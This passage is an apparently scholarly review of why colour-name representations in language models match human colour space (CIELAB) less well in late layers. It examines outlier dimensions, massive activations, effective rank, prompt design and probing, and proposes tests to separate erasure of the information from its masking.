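There is only slight evidence so far that training on images ties colour words to colours more directly, as one would expect. PaliGemma2-3B, which adds images to Gemma-2-2B, showed more agreement between languages than the original model in the middle layer (.54 against .44), but slightly less at the embeddings and about the same at the end. Loyola and colleagues treat the effect of images on the match with CIELAB as an open question. GPT-4's similarity ratings improved on those of earlier GPT models as much for pitch as for colour, so they do not settle the question either.

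## Does the late fall mean that the structure is lost?

A weaker match in the last layers can have three explanations. Later layers may have erased the colour information. The information may still be there, but other differences between the activations may have grown so large that they determine the distances. Or the information may be available at other tokens, which the measurement did not include. Singh and Chopra describe where the match weakens but do not explain why. Loyola and colleagues propose causes but support them only with correlations. Research on other words and other models suggests that large, unrelated differences account for at least part of the fall, but nobody has tested this for colour.

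Complete erasure is less likely than it sounds, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. To remove a colour ring, a layer would have to add the ring's exact opposite. Models can learn to do that, but it is much easier to add something larger that obscures the ring.

### One coordinate can hide a ring

Suppose a layer places red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Neighbouring hues have a cosine dissimilarity of 1 and opposite hues of 2, so RSA with the human ring is 1. A later layer adds a third coordinate unrelated to hue, such as one that tracks whether a comma is likely to come next. This coordinate is 0 for red and green and 5 for yellow and blue.

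| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Red–green | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow–blue | 2 | .08 |

Yellow and blue, which should be as far apart as any two hues, are now the closest pair. Red and green are still the farthest apart. The two effects cancel exactly, so RSA drops to 0. But the first two coordinates haven't changed, so a probe that uses only those two still identifies every hue.

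The new coordinate doesn't have to be as large as 5. If its value for yellow and blue is t, their dissimilarity is 2/(1 + t²), which falls below that of the neighbours when t exceeds 1. RSA drops from .98 to 0 at that point. With more colours the drop would be less abrupt, but a gradual change in the activations can still produce a steep fall in a layer profile.

A component that is equally large for all four hues shrinks the dissimilarities but keeps their order, so it does not hide the ring. It hides the ring only if it differs from one colour to another.

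### Dominant dimensions in real models

Earlier research on word meaning found a very similar pattern. The last layers of several models hardly matched people's similarity ratings for words, and some researchers concluded that these layers specialise in the training task. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the poor match to between one and five dimensions out of 768. In the last layer of XLNet, a model from 2019, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of .77. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosine similarities after they removed the most influential dimension explained less than 5% of the variation in the similarities before.

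They then standardised the activations by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions varied equally. They compared the result with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. After standardisation, the late layers matched the human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. Subtracting the averages alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant dimensions also varied far more than the rest.

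This is the best reason to doubt that the late fall for colour means the structure is lost, but the models were small and the test used general vocabulary. Standardising also wouldn't recover the ring formed by the four hues above, because it would make all three coordinates equally large and leave every pair of hues equally far apart. In a model with thousands of dimensions, standardising reduces a single dominant dimension to a tiny share of the distance, but it does the same to a ring that lies in only two dimensions. Standardising presumably worked for word meaning because that information is spread over many dimensions, which may or may not be true of hue.

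Newer models have dominant dimensions too. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and looked for dimensions of the last layer whose values were extreme for at least half of the passages. They found 4 to 38 per model, out of several thousand. Most are not extreme in earlier layers, so the extreme values appear at about the depth where the colour match is weakest.

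In most of the models, these dimensions promote common words such as "the" and "in". When Macocco and colleagues set Llama's 12 outlier dimensions to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.2% to 41.8%. Setting 12 random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The distance between two colours in a late layer may therefore depend heavily on how likely a common word is to follow each of them.

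Four of the eight models are closely related to a model in the colour study. The last column shows how much the match falls for up to 1,000 English colour names.

| Model with outlier count | Outlier dimensions | Model in the colour study | Fall in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 6 | Gemma-2-9B | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | Llama-3.1-8B | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | Mistral-7B | 79% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | Qwen2.5-7B | 88% |

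Among the four models, the more outlier dimensions a model had, the more of the match it lost. This order would occur by chance 1 time in 24, and the two Qwen models differ in size, so the evidence is weak. The link would still be worth checking, because removing a few dozen dimensions and recomputing the score takes little effort.

### Does the first token distort the averages?

A different kind of extreme value could affect the averaged readings. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input and, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), stay largely constant through most middle layers.

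A last-token reading leaves out the first token's vector, but an average over all tokens may include it. Loyola and colleagues exclude only the filler tokens, so their average apparently includes the special start marker that many tokenizers put before the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, one of the models in the colour study, a start marker in first position triggers the massive activations.

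The effect on the distances is not obvious. Let b be the marker's vector and s the sum of the vectors of the name's own tokens. The average over T tokens is (b + s)/T, and cosine dissimilarity ignores length, so only b + s matters. If b is much longer than s, the dissimilarity of two names is approximately

‖s₁ − s₂‖² / (2‖b‖²),

counting only the parts of s₁ and s₂ at right angles to b. The marker can attend only to itself, so b is the same for every name and does not disturb the order of the distances. But the comparison is now between sums of token vectors instead of averages. A name with four tokens will tend to have a longer sum than a name with one, and the two will lie far apart even if they describe nearly the same colour. The number of tokens has become a nuisance dimension.

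This distortion would begin early. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the first token's vector in six models. The vector has an ordinary size at layer 0, then grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within about the first five layers. This timing would fit a colour match that is best at the start and then weakens.

The first token can't be the whole explanation. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than ten times as long, so the distortion should ease where the colour match is lowest. The match also fell when only the last token was read, from .24 to .09 in Llama-3.1-8B and from .23 to .06 in Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the first token out of the average would show how much it contributes to the fall. Changing the models to prevent the distortion would be harder. *Massive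 Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their output, and the massive activations reappeared in that channel.

### What the colour probes found

If the distances are misleading, a probe is a better test of whether the colour information is still there. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six colour tasks. The task they report in most detail was to classify colour names as warm (red to yellow) or cool (green to blue-purple), where guessing would be right half the time.

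| Model | Best accuracy | Probe's best layer | Layer with the best CIELAB match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96.7% | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8% | 2 | 0 |

The last column comes from the control with 122 English names, while the probes used names in ten languages, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, they don't support the claim that accuracy is highest exactly where the match with CIELAB peaks. In all three models, warm and cool colours became easier to tell apart over the first few layers while the distances became less like CIELAB. We would expect this if the colour information remains but other differences outweigh it.

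After layers 2 to 10, accuracy declined on all six tasks, so the colour also becomes harder to read in late layers. The colour information may be partly erased, or the probe may be too weak to read it, because dimensions with extreme values can make a simple classifier harder to train.

High accuracy on this task is only modest evidence of a ring. The probe only has to label each name warm or cool, and it could learn from its training names that "red" and "orange" are warm and "green" is cool. It would then correctly classify new names containing those words, even if the word vectors were random. Loyola and colleagues do not describe a control with shuffled labels that would measure this effect.

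They also argue that the match with CIELAB predicts how well the probes do. Their main result is a correlation of .70 (p = .035) across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, for the made-up colour names. A correlation of .70 has that p-value when it is calculated from about nine layers. With all 33, the p-value would be far below .001, so they seem to have probed only some of the layers.

The correlation of .70 is one of 120, which come from four measures of the match, five tasks and six combinations of model and data set. Of the 120, 15 (12.5%) were significant, while chance alone would produce about six. The average absolute correlation across all 120 was .38, but it would be .29 even for two unrelated quantities measured at nine independent layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes high correlations by chance even more common. So the link between the match and the probes may exist,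 but it is much weaker than .70 suggests.

### Do late layers run out of dimensions?

To explain the fall, Loyola and colleagues point to effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of activations spreads over. Let σⱼ be the singular values, which state how far the activations extend along each main direction, and let pⱼ be each one's share of their total. In its usual form,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

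Effective rank is 10 when ten directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one direction dominates completely. The researchers suggest that late layers compress the activations into few directions to predict the next token, and that this loses fine distinctions between colours. Across the layers of each model, effective rank correlated with the match, with coefficients from .76 to nearly 1.

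Such correlations are easy to get, even between unrelated quantities. If two unrelated quantities both fall in a straight line by 1 unit from the first layer to the last, each with random scatter of .1 around its line, their correlation will be about .89. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions in use, which would strengthen such correlations further.

A layer can keep its colour structure when its effective rank falls. A perfect ring needs only two dimensions, and CIELAB has three, so a fall from, say, 60 effective dimensions to 20 would leave plenty of room for colour. Conversely, a layer that gave each colour its own independent direction would have a very high effective rank but no ring. Whether the structure survives depends on which directions the layer loses, and effective rank doesn't measure that.

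Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, give another reason to doubt that the structure is lost. They computed an entropy closely related to effective rank for several kinds of model. In models that predict the next token, this entropy was lowest in the middle layers, which also did best on most other tasks. Their entropy describes how the tokens within one text are spread, while the effective rank in the colour study describes how different colours are spread, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, their result shows that strong compression can accompany useful representations.

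To test the explanation of this middle-layer dip, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated changes from one layer to the next instead of levels, which removes any shared trend. They found that entropy dropped where the first token's vector grew (an average correlation of −.9). When they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B, entropy stayed at .4 to .5 bits instead of dropping to .02. Researchers could run both tests on colour, checking whether the match drops at the same layers as effective rank and whether it recovers when they prevent the compression.

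### Preparing for the next token

The other proposed cause is the training task. The last layer's vector is used only to produce scores for the next token. If the same words are likely to follow two colour names, the task does not require their last-layer vectors to differ, however different the colours look.

Late layers do worse than middle layers on many tasks other than prediction. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. An earlier, smaller study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found an advantage of at least 2%. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these figures, so an advantage of 2% is weaker evidence than one of 16%.

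Their comparison with image models is more informative about the cause, and suggests that learning to predict what comes next produces the late decline. In four models that learn from labels, from hidden patches or from altered versions of a picture, accuracy rose until the last layer. In AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of a picture, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as it does in language models. The five models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is not conclusive. BERT's flatter colour profile also fits this explanation, because BERT learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one.

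This explains why the match would be low at the end, but not why it peaks so early. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that linear probes on a set of science questions did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, while next-token prediction kept improving to the last layer. Colour names match CIELAB best in roughly the first quarter, before the range where those probes did best. The explanation doesn't fit emotion well either, because the emotion match lasts into the late layers of models that are also trained on next-token prediction.

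### The prompts ask for nothing

Singh and Chopra kept their prompts minimal to avoid adding extra meaning. As a result, none of them requires an answer that depends on the item. After "The description of the color given as #9B081A", the most likely next word could well be "is", whatever the colour. The late layers can predict that word without using the hue, so the prompt itself may cause the late fall.

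A study of the night sky gives the best evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found that models arrange 188 stars and constellations roughly as they lie in the sky. They tested seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. One set of 25 prompts asked for neighbours, as in "the closest constellation to X is". A second set dealt with other topics, as in "the name of X comes from".

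With the prompts about neighbours, the sky map was among the eight strongest directions of variation in all but one model. At the best layers, a linear fit to those eight directions explained 65% to 85% of the variation in position for objects left out of the fit, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. With the other prompts, the same test found almost nothing. A weak map appeared only when the fit included 32 directions, and it faded in later layers. The models evidently have some of this information in both cases, but the map is among the strongest patterns in the activations only when the next word depends on it.

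Part of the contrast may come from the choice of prompts. The wordings used were those that had worked best in earlier trials, and the general prompts differ much more from one another in topic. These differences could account for the strongest directions and leave the map in weaker ones. Comparing a single question about position with a single question about something else would avoid this problem.

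The same study contains a real example of a late nuisance dimension. In Mistral Large 2, which has 88 layers, the sky map was clear at layer 66. From layer 79 to 87, a new direction rose to the top of the list, and it depended mainly on the last word of the prompt, such as "near" or "beside".

### What later tokens can still read

Even if the hue has disappeared from the last layer at the end of the prompt, the model can still use it when it goes on to write "maroon". The last layer's vector is used only to choose the next token. When the model processes each new token, attention at each layer reads what the earlier tokens held at that same layer, so the structure in the middle layers remains available as long as the prompt is in context.

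Singh and Chopra's example answers confirm that information about the colour survives somewhere in the models. For #AAC901, the models' continuations included "yellow-green", shares of 67.8% red, 81.2% green and 0.4% blue, and a hue of about 75 degrees. The correct values are 66.7%, 78.8%, 0.4% and 69 degrees. For #73B7C3, one continuation was "cool light blue". However, the models may have worked these answers out from the digits of the code, so the answers don't show that the models used the ring.

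Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Csordás and others, which found that computation shifts partway through the network from serving later tokens to serving the current prediction. If this also applies to colour, one would expect the middle layers to contain the information that later tokens need, and a fall after those layers would be normal.

### Tests that would settle it

The three explanations predict different results at the last layer.

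| The hue is … | A probe beats its shuffled control | The match returns without the dominant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| erased | No | No |
| outweighed | Yes | Yes |
| available only at other tokens | Only at those tokens | No |

The probe would predict the sine and cosine of the hue angle, because hues of 359 and 1 degrees are almost the same. All names that share a colour word should be in the same set, training or test, so that the probe cannot succeed by memorising the hue of each word. As a control, the researcher would give each colour word the hue of another and repeat the training. At every layer, only the margin over this control would count as evidence of colour.

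Researchers should identify the dominant dimensions from ordinary text, not from the colours. Otherwise they could keep removing dimensions until a ring appeared by chance. As a control, they should remove the same number of random dimensions. They should also correct the earlier layers in the same way, because the match at the peak might rise too, and the late fall would then remain.

A third test changes the prompt. The next word depends on the hue after "Is this color closer to orange or to purple? #9B081A", but not after "Does this code contain a letter? #9B081A". The question has to come first because the tokens of the colour code cannot attend to anything after them. If the match in the late layers is clearly better with the colour question, the original prompts caused at least part of the fall. Even with that question, the late layers might group the colours by the two possible answers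 rather than in a ring, so questions with more possible answers would be better.

None of this would show that the model uses the ring. Showing that requires an intervention, such as rotating activations within the plane of the ring and comparing the effect with that of an equal rotation in a random plane. The closest precedents involve other curves, and the descriptions here follow Berdnikov and Liokumovich's summary. Engels and others (2025) found that models place the days of the week on a circle and rotate it to work out which day comes five days after Friday. Gurnee and others (2026) found that a model tracks the length of a line of text along a curve, which attention then twists to compare the length with the permitted width.

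Their own sky map shows that a clear shape in a model's layers doesn't prove that the model uses it. The map places objects with an error of at least 12 degrees, but the models that can reason before answering gave the coordinates of most stars to within 1 degree when asked directly. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did so for over 70% of the objects, although its sky map was barely detectable. These models must get the coordinates from another source, and a language model could likewise name colours correctly without using its colour ring.

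The intervention should cover several layers, not only the one with the best match, because in Cacioli's number experiment shifts had the clearest effect at a different layer from the one with the clearest order. If rotating the colour ring changed the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 25, while a probe could still decode the hue at both, the model would have finished using the ring before the match declined.
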